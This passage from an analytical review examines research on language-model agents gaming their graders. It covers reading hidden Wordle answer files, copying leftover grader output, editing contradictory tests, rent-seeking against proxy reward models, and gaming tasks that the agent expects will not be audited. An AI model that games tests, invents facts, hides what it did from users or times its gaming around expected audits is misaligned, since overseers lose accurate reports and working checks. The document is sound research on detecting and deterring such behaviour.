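In one test, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with hints on every problem and then mixed problems with and without hints. They measured detection by F1, which equals 1 when a detector flags every gamed response and nothing else. In mathematics, TRACE scored close to 1, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the 72-billion-parameter model scored under 0.1.

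TRACE can't show that gaming is easier than honest work, because it relies on that assumption. It would miss a loophole that took as long to work out as the problem itself. It could also falsely flag a model that keeps writing long after it has found the answer honestly.

In the TRACE experiments, the length of the written reasoning changed in much the same way for gaming and honest models, so the models that gamed weren't saving tokens. The reward was 1 or 0 whatever the length, so shorter reasoning earned nothing extra. In the cost-benefit inequality, the hint therefore raised the chance of success rather than lowering the cost. The "effort" that TRACE measures is the computation a model needs before it can answer, and the reward didn't penalize that computation.

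### Hiding the answer to a word game

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied how hard gaming was without training the agents. The agents played Wordle, in which a player has a few attempts to guess a secret five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters were right. The agents could also browse a set of files, one of which contained the word. Roth and colleagues counted a run as gaming if their software detected that the agent had read that file. They hid the file in six ways.

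| Level | Where the answer file was |
|---|---|
| 0 | In the agent's home folder, and the instructions gave its location |
| 1 | In the home folder among other files |
| 2 | One folder down |
| 3 | Two folders down, with decoys at each level |
| 4 | In a larger set of folders with more decoys |
| 5 | As at level 4, but encrypted, with the key in a separate folder |

Each of five models ran 30 times per level, and gaming fell as the level rose. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 each read the file in every run at level 0 and in none of 150 runs at the higher levels.

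A more likely explanation than effort for the drop from 100% to zero is that the two models never looked, and so didn't know the file was there. Level 1 takes hardly any more effort, because an agent needs only one more command, to list the files in the folder it is already in, and the instructions said that file operations did not count as game turns. Both models were capable of finding such files, since in a wider set of games with answers hidden at level 2, Qwen read them in 12% of runs and Kimi in 1.8%.

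Level 0 may also have changed what the agents thought they were allowed to do. An agent whose instructions say where a file is could reasonably assume it is meant to read the file. If so, obedience explains some of the 100%, and the fall at level 1 exaggerates the effect of making gaming harder. Only the encryption at level 5 adds work after the agent has found the file, and that work includes finding the key.

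In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, with 20 runs per model. They often played several games before first reading the file, but once a model had read it, it nearly always did so again. An agent that weighs effort should behave this way because it no longer has to search for the file. An agent that repeats whatever worked should too, and some of the pattern may arise only because some models are more inclined to game than others. Still, the late start suggests that in the early games many agents had not found the file, rather than found it and declined to use it.

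### Harder puzzles

Roth and colleagues also tested the second prediction. They took three puzzles with the same kind of answer file and added to each a bug that the agent could find by reading the game's code. In Wordle, for example, the game completed any guess shorter than five letters with letters from the secret word. They made the puzzles harder in five steps. They cut the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two. In the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, they raised the number of disks from three to seven. In the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, they raised the number of random moves that scrambled the board from 5 to 50.

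Gaming rose with difficulty for most models and puzzles. Each combination of model, puzzle and difficulty level had only ten runs, so individual figures are rough. If a model games in three of ten runs, its true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 65%. The evidence for the trend is that it appears across five models.

These changes affect two different terms of the inequality. Fewer guesses in Wordle lower the chance that honest play succeeds. More disks increase the effort it takes, since the shortest legal solution goes from 7 moves to 127, while a player who exploits the bug can stack the disks in any order. Wordle also helps rule out another explanation, that agents game more on harder tasks simply because they spend longer on them and find more loopholes. A game with two guesses is shorter than one with six, so longer play cannot explain any rise in gaming when there are fewer guesses.

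Models' written reasoning sometimes resembles the comparison in the inequality. While looking through files for the secret word, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that "a direct deduction seems unlikely with only one guess remaining". Such passages are consistent with the claim that agents literally weigh their options, but a model's written reasons may not be what caused its behavior.

### Longer jobs

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models work closer to what people use them for, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The loopholes were of a kind found in ordinary test set-ups. One task was to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight tool calls (commands or programs that the agent runs). OpenAI's o3 instead found a file left over from the grading system that already listed the records, and copied them in two calls.

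Each task had a standard and a hard version. The hard version had two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks, but the same loopholes. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. All 13 models gamed the hard version at a higher rate. The rate rose from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Thaman cautions that neither increase is statistically significant by itself, and that the claim is based on the pattern across models.

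Task length is a serious rival explanation here, because an agent that makes twice as many tool calls has twice as many chances to come across a stray file. The last column of the table gives the expected gaming rate on hard tasks if each tool call carried the same chance of gaming as on standard tasks.

| Model | Standard | Hard | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
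| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

For the models that game most, length alone predicts slightly more gaming than Thaman observed, so their results are no evidence that difficulty matters in any other way. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o rarely game, but they gamed hard tasks two to four times as often as length predicts. This supports the second prediction, although the counts behind such low rates are small. The calculation is crude because it applies the median length of honest runs to every model.

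Training made more difference than difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero gamed 13.9% of the time on standard tasks, over three times V3's rate on hard ones. Because all of the later training differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But a rule based only on the task's payoffs doesn't predict a gap between two models facing the same task. Explaining this gap also requires a difference in the models' skill, in what they notice, or in what training has made habitual.

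Thaman also joined the tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Gaming rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. Thaman interprets this as shortcuts becoming more attractive once the agent can no longer verify its own work and so can't tell whether honest work has succeeded. A lower perceived chance of honest success is a plausible explanation, but the fifth step also differs from the fourth in other ways.

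Finally, Thaman made gaming harder by protecting the grader's files, checking intermediate steps and restricting what agents could read. Gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). The result is useful to designers, but it tests the first prediction poorly because removing the leftover file from the log task makes copying from it impossible, not just harder. Any theory of gaming predicts that agents won't use a loophole that has been removed.

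### Tasks that nobody can do honestly

If gaming rises as honest work gets harder, it should be highest where honest work cannot succeed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created this situation by altering the tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so that any program that passes has violated the specification. In one task, a correct function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test required 3. The two sets contained 103 short problems and 349 tasks from real software projects. Each task was altered in two ways, once by giving a single test a wrong expected value and once by adding a test that contradicted an existing one.

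The eight models tested could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed. The strict instructions in the table told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The figures are for OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Tasks | Instructions | Runs gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, one wrong test | Strict | 2.9% |
| Short problems, contradictory tests | Strict | 1% |
| Short problems, contradictory tests | Loose | 92% |
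| Software projects, one wrong test | Strict | 76% |
| Software projects, contradictory tests | Strict | 54% |
| Software projects, contradictory tests | Loose | 66% |
| Software projects, contradictory tests | Strict, with a way to ask for help | 9% |

An honest pass was impossible in every row, yet gaming ranged from 1% to 92%, so making honest success impossible is not enough to produce gaming. Some of the difference between the two sets of tasks may come from how hard gaming was. On the software projects, the models could use tools to edit files, including the tests, whereas on the short problems they had no tools and had to write a function that passed. But the two sets also differ in many other ways, including the length and complexity of the work.

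The strict instructions probably changed what the model took success to be, so their effect doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that wording alone should not matter. Both versions forbade changing the tests, and neither altered what the tests would accept. But only the strict version told the model what to do when the tests were wrong, so a model could complete its assignment by stopping and explaining. Roth and colleagues found a weaker effect in their puzzles, where explicitly forbidding hacks reduced gaming in all five models but didn't eliminate it.

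The effect of letting models ask for help is harder to explain with the rule. An option that earns nothing should not displace one that earns something, yet this option cut gaming from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The OpenAI models may treat a recognised way of giving up as a kind of success. Another possible explanation is that the run ended as soon as the model asked for help, so the model lost its remaining chances to game.

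Zhong and colleagues found that, on the software projects, models gamed more on tasks that had been easier in their original, solvable form. This appears to contradict the second prediction, but a task's original difficulty cannot affect the chance of an honest pass once the tests are impossible. It may well affect how hard the task is to game, since an agent often has to understand a program before it can make the program satisfy a false test. Zhong and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and if they are right, the result supports the first prediction. One way to check would be to analyze each method of gaming separately. Inverting a line in a test file takes little understanding of the program, so the effect should be weak for the Claude models, which gamed mainly by editing tests, and stronger for GPT-5 and o3, which used a wider range of tricks.

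### More capable agents

The inequality alone doesn't determine whether more capable agents should game more, so researchers have had to test it. The first systematic study predates current language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. As a check, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations in some settings.

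With five of the nine proxies, the more capable agents ended up with lower true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. In one traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway with little disruption. Larger networks learned to block the ramp, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic example.

The proxy paid for blocking the ramp whatever the size of the network. What changed was whether the agent found that behaviour and could carry it out. A cost-benefit model can describe this as a fall in the cost of gaming, but it would have to measure that cost separately from the behaviour, and the size of a network is at best an indirect measure. Capability sometimes favoured the intended behaviour instead. When Pan and colleagues rewarded Riverraid agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, the larger ones flew better,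 lived longer and also scored more points, which was the true objective. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without flying.)

Later results on language models are equally mixed. In *ImpossibleBench*, the strongest OpenAI model gamed most, while the newer Claude models gamed less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) compares several such studies and finds no consistent relation between capability and the frequency of gaming, though more capable models game in more sophisticated ways. Rogero also reports that agents often switch to a more laborious route when someone closes an easier one. When developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands.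 The rule predicts this for an agent with a wide margin in favour of gaming. An experimenter who makes one loophole harder therefore also has to watch the others.

### Gaming that paid but was rarely learned

An agent may also fail to game when gaming would clearly earn it more reward. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to produce gaming on purpose. It assembled about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of loophole, each with its own faulty grader. Some loopholes were trivial, such as one whose grader accepted any program containing a particular string in a comment. Every problem description included a clue from which a model could in principle work out the loophole.

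The group then trained Qwen 3 models, chiefly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. They tried single and repeated attempts, different mixtures of loopholes and different training settings. The models were very slow to learn gaming, if they learned it at all. In one run, the gap between the faulty grader's reward and a sound grader's reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. This gap overstates the gaming, because some of it came from honest but buggy programs that the faulty grader accepted. Gaming became common only when the group told the models to look for loopholes.

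A further experiment shows that inability was not the whole reason. The group fine-tuned larger models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of loophole and tested them on the other 13 kinds.

| Model | Told to look for loopholes | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | about 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | about 35% | about 25% |

When told to look for loopholes, GPT-OSS and Qwen exploited the new ones equally often. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited many of them and Qwen almost none. The loopholes took the same work to use in both cases, so this gap, like the one between the two DeepSeek models, comes from the models rather than the task. However, as with Wordle at level 0, telling a model to look for loopholes also gives it permission to use them.

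By contrast, a Qwen model learned to copy the mathematics hints almost at once. Every problem there had the same loophole in the same place, so each success made the same behaviour more likely on the next problem. With 26 kinds of loophole, inserting a magic string earns no reward on problems that need some other trick. A general habit of looking for weaknesses in the grader would work on all of them, but EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models do not readily generalise in this way. The replicator equation predicts slow learning if each trick starts out rare and success with one does little to make the others more common. A literal cost-benefit account can also explain the result, but only if we assume the models didn't know which loopholes were available. It then predicts gaming only where the benefits exceed the costs and the agent has noticed the opportunity.

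### Costlier, or only harder to notice?

The rate of gaming can be written as a product:

chance of noticing the loophole × chance of using it once noticed

Making gaming harder can reduce how often the agent notices a loophole or how often it uses one it has noticed. Only a fall in the second shows that the agent responds to how hard the loophole is to use. Suppose an agent sees the name of the answer file in 12 of 30 Wordle runs and opens the file in 9 of them. When the file is deeper in the folders, the agent sees it in 4 of 30 runs and opens it in 3. Gaming has fallen from 30% to 10% of runs, but the agent still opens the file 75% of the time it sees it, so the whole fall comes from noticing the file less often. If the agent had still seen the file in 12 runs but opened it in only 3, the fall would have come from use. This calculation needs only a log of every command, which a set-up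 like Roth and colleagues' can provide.

Logs alone cannot separate the effects of awareness and effort, because an agent chooses whether to look for a loophole. An agent that expects a long and fruitless search may not start, and its failure to notice the loophole would then be a response to the effort required. Agents that look are also likely to be the ones most willing to use what they find. The experimenter therefore has to randomly assign which agents know about the loophole, and vary the required effort separately.

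In Wordle, this could mean telling some agents exactly where the file is and what it contains, and telling the others nothing. Within each group, the penalty for opening the file would range from zero to five of the six guesses, and the instructions would state it. Suppose a win is worth 1 and each guess used subtracts 0.1. An honest player who wins 90% of games and uses four guesses on average scores 0.5. An agent that opens the file needs one guess and scores 0.9, minus 0.1 for each guess lost to the penalty, so the two routes score the same when the penalty is four guesses. If informed agents respond to the penalty, their gaming should fall most steeply around that point. If only discovery matters, they should game equally often at every penalty.

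The instructions in every group should say that reading the file is against the rules, so that models don't assume it is permitted. Some models might then stop gaming altogether, leaving nothing to measure. But the five models tested on Roth and colleagues' puzzles sometimes gamed even when their instructions forbade it, so suitable models exist.

Training experiments need a different design because a delay in learning to game can come from either source. The table uses the earlier replicator equation example, in which honest work starts at 20% of behaviour and earns 0.3 on average.

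| Gaming loophole | Starting share | Reward minus cost | Time to become as common as honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| Ten times rarer | 0.01% | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| Costlier by 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.8 | 10.6 |

The two harder loopholes take almost equally long to catch up, so the slower learning in the mathematics experiment could reflect either rarity or a lower payoff, for instance if the model sometimes got the arithmetic wrong. However, in each unit of time, the ratio of gaming to honest work doubles for the original and rare loopholes but rises by only about 65% for the one with the lower payoff. On a graph of the logarithm of that ratio against time, rarity moves the line down, while a lower payoff makes it less steep.

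Ordinary policy gradient would make these lines curve, because it slows the growth of rare behaviour. An experimenter would therefore need reference runs in which both quantities are known. They could set the starting share by fine-tuning on more or fewer exploit examples, much as EleutherAI did, and set the cost by deducting a fixed amount from the reward for each gamed answer.

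## Experiments with reward prices, audits and penalties

The cost-benefit inequality also includes the grader's rewards and the penalties from audits. If the rule holds, gaming will shift toward whatever the grader rewards (the third prediction) and fall as the expected penalty rises (the fourth). *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests both predictions on the same small language models. It treats a language model as a firm and the reward model that scores it as the firm's regulator. Rent is the reward the language model gains without improving quality.

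### Measuring rent

Wang and colleagues built their policies and proxy reward models from three families of open models, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, with 1 to 2 billion parameters each. They trained all the proxies on one pool of comparisons between responses, to which the three families contributed equally. The Qwen proxy learned more from the same data, so the researchers gave it 3,000 comparisons instead of 20,000 so that its accuracy matched the others' at about 80%. They used the average score of two larger "gold" reward models as an estimate of true quality. As a check, two language models from a fourth family compared pairs of responses and agreed with the gold score about 86% of the time.

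Proxy and gold rewards share a scale, measured in standard deviations of the scores that responses received before reinforcement learning. On that scale,

rent = proxy reward − gold reward

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward ÷ gain in proxy reward)

If training raises the proxy reward by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the capture index is 0.4, so 40% of the proxy gain is rent. An index above 1 means true quality fell. Wang and Huang's principal-agent model, in which the agent puts less effort into whatever the evaluation misses, is a theoretical counterpart to this index.

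The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Llama policies, each against a Qwen and a Llama proxy, with three runs per pairing. Between 41% and 66% of the final proxy gain was rent. Gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600 while proxy reward kept rising, so nearly all the later proxy gain was rent.

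Some of this rent would appear even if no policy had learned to exploit anything. The proxy scores correlated with the gold scores at about 0.71. If the relationship is linear, a response that scores one standard deviation higher on the proxy will on average score only 0.71 standard deviations higher on gold, which gives a capture index of 0.29. Best-of-n selection, which does not train the policy, produced indices between 0.24 and 0.37 in the same four pairings. Only rent above roughly that level is good evidence of learned gaming.

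Policies extracted less rent from more accurate proxies. When Wang and colleagues kept the best of 64 responses, the average index fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. Proxies also scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but policies did not extract more rent from a proxy of their own family. The cost-benefit rule predicts this, because adding the same bonus to every response does not change their ranking.

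### What each reward model paid for

Neither proxy could check facts, and each rewarded a different substitute for accuracy. Wang and colleagues asked the policies about 300 nonexistent things, including studies, laws, novels and companies. An honest response is that the policy cannot verify the item. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions and counted how many went unanswered, typically because the policy explained how to look up the answer instead.

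| Policy | Proxy used in training | Rent as share of proxy gain | Invented facts | Factual questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | – | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | None yet | – | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% |

Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen proxy already scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. Policies trained on it then invented details almost every time. Both policies had already invented details often before training, so the increase was small, and the Llama proxy provides stronger evidence for the third prediction. Policies trained on the Llama proxy largely stopped inventing facts, but they also stopped answering questions. The Llama policy answered 35% of the factual questions correctly before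 this training and 2% afterwards.

One reward difference fits this account less neatly. On the Llama policy's starting responses, the Llama proxy rewarded invention 0.56 more than honest uncertainty, yet invention fell from 95% to 30%. Deflecting the question may have earned more reward than either, but Wang and colleagues report a preference for deflection only for the Qwen policies.

Sycophancy, by contrast, did not become more common, because neither proxy rewarded it more than correct answers. The researchers measured it by suggesting a wrong answer to each factual question and counting how often the model adopted it. Adopting the wrong answer lowered the gold reward by 0.40 to 1.43 but made little difference to the proxy reward, so sycophantic responses contained a lot of rent. The rule predicts that they would not spread, since gaming should grow where it earns more reward than the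 alternative, not merely where the grader fails to detect it. The result is least certain for the Llama policy trained on the Llama proxy, which committed to an answer too rarely for a precise estimate.

Because these comparisons use different responses, which may differ in other ways, Wang and colleagues also removed one feature at a time from finished responses and rescored them. Removing headings, lists and other formatting reduced the rent by 35% when both policy and proxy were Qwen, but by at most 4% under the Llama proxy. Formatting brought no such rent early in training, so the policy learned to supply it. Together, the eight features they removed accounted for only 6% to 30% of the rent.

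The evidence supports the view that policies behave as if they follow the rule. It cannot show that a policy actually compared prices, because the replicator equation makes the same predictions without assuming any comparison.

### Why equal expected fines should deter equally

In Becker's 1968 model of crime, the fourth prediction holds exactly for a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome. A 2% chance of a fine of 50 deters him as much as a 20% chance of a fine of 5.

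Audits are expensive and fines cost little to impose, so an enforcer could save money by auditing less and fining more. According to *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a firm that could set penalties without limit and was not harmed by false accusations would push the audit rate towards zero and the penalty towards infinity.

An offender's attitude to risk affects whether rare, severe fines deter him more than frequent, mild ones. Suppose he has 100 and values money by its square root. A 50% chance of losing 20 gives him an average utility of about 9.47, while a 10% chance of losing everything gives him 9. The expected fine is 10 in both cases, but the rare, severe fine deters him more. If frequent, mild fines deter better, the offender either likes risk or doesn't respond to the odds as Becker's model assumes. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites research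 on human offenders in which the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment.

### Frequent mild audits against rare severe ones

Wang and colleagues tested Becker's prediction on the Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy. With probability p, the training program audited a response by replacing its proxy reward with its gold reward and deducting F for each point of rent above a tolerance. They set the tolerance so that about 10% of the starting policy's responses exceeded it. They varied p and F but kept pF at 1. The model received no description of the audits, so they could affect its behavior only through its rewards.

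The audits put gold reward into training, so gold reward was no longer a neutral measure of the result. The main outcome was how often two judge models preferred the trained policy's response to the starting policy's.

| Audit rate | Fine per point of excess rent | Judges preferred trained policy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
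| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Across the three rows with equal expected fines, the judges' preference rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare audits with severe fines were barely better than no audits.

The judges measured quality, but the fourth prediction is about gaming. As Becker's model predicts, the 2% and 5% audits reduced rent equally on the capture index, to about half its level without audits. Only the 20% audits reduced it further. The rare severe fines therefore deterred a good deal of gaming without making the responses much better. The index also has a weakness here, because training partly optimised the gold reward used to compute it.

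### More audits also change the reward

An audit in this experiment fines excess rent and replaces the proxy reward with the gold reward. The replacement alone removes the reason to game the audited response, so more frequent audits weaken the incentive to game even when the expected fine stays the same.

The size of this effect follows from the reward formula. Let q be a response's gold reward and ρ its rent, so that its proxy reward is q + ρ. Averaged over audited and unaudited cases, the response earns

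q + (1 − p)ρ − pF × (rent above the tolerance)

With pF equal to 1, each extra point of rent above the tolerance changes the policy's expected reward by (1 − p) − 1, or −p, which is a loss of 0.02 at the 2% audit rate and 0.20 at the 20% rate. Below the tolerance, where there is no fine, each extra point adds 0.98 and 0.80 respectively. Although the expected fines are equal, the expected reward for gaming is lower at the 20% rate, so Becker's model would itself predict less gaming there.

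Wang and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a partial control, shown in the row with 5% audits and no fine. Replacing the reward alone raised the judges' preference by 1.4 points over no audit, while replacing it and imposing the fine raised it by 4.3 points. They conclude that deterrence accounts for most of the effect. This is reasonable for fines at a 5% audit rate, but the disputed comparison is between audit rates, and they did not run the control at 2% or 20%.

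The missing runs matter because, by a rough calculation, gold reward could explain much or all of the 4.2-point improvement between the 2% and 20% audit rates. If its benefit grew in proportion to the audit rate, it would be about 0.6 points at 2% and 5.6 points at 20%, a difference of 5 points. The benefit probably grows more slowly, since using gold reward for every response added only 9.1 points, but a power curve through the measured gains at 5% and 100% still gives a difference of about 2.5 points. However, nearly all the improvement came between 2% and 5%, where the share of gold reward hardly changed. This is evidence against the explanation, although the three runs at 5% varied too much for the pattern to be reliable.

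They attribute part of the effect to noise in training. For a response with one point of excess rent, the fine averages 1 at every audit rate, but its standard deviation is 7 at the 2% rate and 2 at the 20% rate. Each training step used 512 responses, a tenth of which were above the tolerance at the start, so the 2% audits would have fined about one response per step and the 20% audits about ten. At the 2% rate, a single very large fine can dominate an update and teach the policy little about rent in general. A risk-neutral agent that knew the odds would be indifferent between the two schemes, so if noise caused the difference, the result reflects how the policy learns rather than how such an agent would choose.

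A cleaner experiment would leave the proxy reward in place after an audit and deduct only the fine. Extra rent above the tolerance would then add exactly zero reward on average at all three audit rates. The experimenter could also deduct the average fine from every offending response to measure the effect of the noise from random audits.

Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which checked responses that one proxy scored much higher than the other. These worked about as well per audit as random ones. The researchers found tentative evidence that policies learn to stay just below the threshold of a predictable audit rule.

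A length penalty did worse than no audit. It cut the average response from 424 tokens to 152, but the judges preferred the trained policy only 60.4% of the time, and the capture index rose to 0.60. For Qwen policies, longer responses tended to have slightly higher gold reward, so the penalty probably discouraged useful detail as well as padding.

### When the auditor also responds to incentives

The researchers fixed the audit rate in those experiments. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the auditor a second learning agent that has reward deducted for each audit, and this changes the effect of a harsher penalty.

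In the report's first example, gaming earns 0.75 more than honest work before any fine, so with a fine of 2 the two have the same expected payoff at an audit rate of 37.5%. Above that rate, the agent works honestly and the auditor finds nothing, so auditing is no longer worthwhile and the rate falls. Below it, the agent games again and auditing becomes worthwhile. The only equilibrium audit rate is therefore 37.5%, where the agent is indifferent between gaming and honest work.

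The auditor must also be indifferent. Suppose it earns 1 for catching gaming, loses 0.2 for flagging honest work and pays 0.1 for every audit. If the agent is honest a fraction h of the time, an audit earns (1 − h) − 0.2h − 0.1 on average, which is zero when h is 75%. In general, the balance is at

share of honest work = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

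audit rate = agent's gain from gaming ÷ penalty

In this model, the size of the penalty does not affect how often the agent games. If the designer doubles the penalty to 4, the auditor halves its audit rate to 18.75% and the agent still games 25% of the time. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 2 reduces gaming to about 14%.

This result is consistent with the fourth prediction, because the agent still compares its gain with the expected fine. But anyone who looked only at penalties and rates of gaming would see that gaming did not fall as penalties rose, and might wrongly conclude that the agent ignored them. An experimenter has to hold the audit rate fixed, as Wang and colleagues did, or at least record it.

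Agarwal and colleagues warn that learning agents will not generally settle at this balance, because each keeps adjusting to the other. They therefore propose changing the rewards during training. In their experiment, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs or declined to, and a second tried to write a test exposing a bug. A controller switched among eight sets of rewards according to how well each had worked. The share of responses that were wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%, while training with fixed rewards left it at about 60%.

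This is weak evidence about penalties. The researchers ran each method only once and did not vary the penalty and the audit rate separately. A wrong program is also not necessarily an attempt to game the grader. On a separate set of 400 problems, the model made fewer wrong attempts but declined so often that it solved fewer problems than a model trained with a simple fixed reward. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, and do not claim that the agent reasons about reward.

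### Audits the agent can see coming

Deterrence also depends on the agent not knowing which cases the auditor will check. According to the summary in *Blindfold* (2026), Gans and Holden (2026) find in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* that random oversight deters a utility-maximising agent only if the agent cannot learn of the audit before it acts.

In the first example, with a 40% audit rate and a fine of 2, honest work earns slightly more than gaming. But if the agent can tell in advance which tasks the auditor will check, it works honestly on those and games the other 60% with no risk of a fine, even though the audit rate and the fine haven't changed.

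Even an unreliable clue about which tasks will be audited can make gaming worthwhile again. Suppose something in the prompt correctly indicates whether an audit is coming 70% of the time. When the clue points to no audit, the chance of one is 0.12/0.54, or about 22%, and the expected fine falls to 0.44. Gaming is then worthwhile, so the agent games on the 54% of tasks where the clue points to no audit. To deter gaming despite such clues, a designer needs a larger fine or more audits than would be enough if the agent knew only the average audit rate.

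*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, an earlier economic paper, models a principal who hides from an agent whether a task is real or a test. The uncertainty can lead some misaligned agents to reveal themselves and others to behave as the principal wants. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* notes that an agent responds to the audit rate it expects, so if it underestimates the rate, the penalty must be correspondingly higher to deter it.

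### Telling agents that an auditor will check

Announcing an audit to a trained model without training it further comes closer to testing the literal claim. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* did this with 20 small programming tasks. As in *ImpossibleBench*, each task included a test that contradicted the specification. The instructions told agents to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. For half of the agents, the instructions also said that a human auditor would review every change to their files.

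Five models completed 600 runs. The last two rows of the table show models added later, which were not part of the planned test.

| Model | Gamed without the notice | Gamed with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |

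Across the five planned models, the notice reduced the odds of gaming by an estimated 40%, with a 95% interval from a 65% reduction to a 2% increase. The effect was not statistically significant before or after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.060 and 0.093). The change varied widely between models. Kimi's gaming fell by more than half, whereas DeepSeek's and Qwen's hardly changed.

Kimi changed its behaviour without further training. This could be explained by a habit triggered by the mention of an auditor, but not by a fixed habit. The lack of response from DeepSeek and Qwen doesn't refute the fourth prediction, because the notice mentioned a review but no penalty, and an agent that expects nothing to happen after a review has an expected fine of zero. Their reasoning shows that both models had at least noticed the notice. Among runs in which they gamed, the share of reasoning that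 considered detection rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen. In one run, Qwen edited a test after reasoning that "a human auditor should understand that the fix was necessary".

The same experiment also put some agents under pressure. Some were told that they had failed repeatedly and been criticised for it, and others that they faced shutdown. The combined effect of pressure was significant before correction (p = 0.046) but not after (p = 0.093). In a later analysis of the three planned models that gamed, the gaming rate rose from 68% to 86% with repeated failure but was 67% with the shutdown threat. The rule would explain the first result if past failures made an honest pass look less likely. The second result is harder to explain with the rule, because honest work could not pass these tests, so a greater penalty for failing should have made gaming more attractive.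 The models may not have believed the threat.

### Wording and stated intentions

Adding one more sentence to the instructions had the strongest effect. It stated that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that reporting such a conflict was an acceptable outcome. In 280 extra runs with this sentence, none of the seven models gamed, although the five that had gamed before had done so in 88% of comparable runs.

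The sentence also changed what counted as success, as the strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench* probably did, so this result is not clear evidence against the fifth prediction. The original instructions named two standards, passing the tests and following the specification, without ranking them. Some of what the researchers counted as gaming may therefore have been an honest misreading of ambiguous instructions. Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation where the agents hid what they did. Gemini gamed in all 120 of its original runs and never clearly explained the conflict to the user.

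A separate part of the study gives cleaner evidence that wording matters. Seven models answered 27 questions about taking a smaller sum today or a larger one later. A sentence about being under pressure multiplied their estimated discount rate by 2.8 when it came in a new conversation and by 12.6 when it followed a first round of answers. The sums and delays were the same in both cases, so a rule based only on payoffs does not predict the gap. The study's proposed explanation is that a model takes a repeated question as a request for a different answer. The models made these choices about imaginary payoffs, however.

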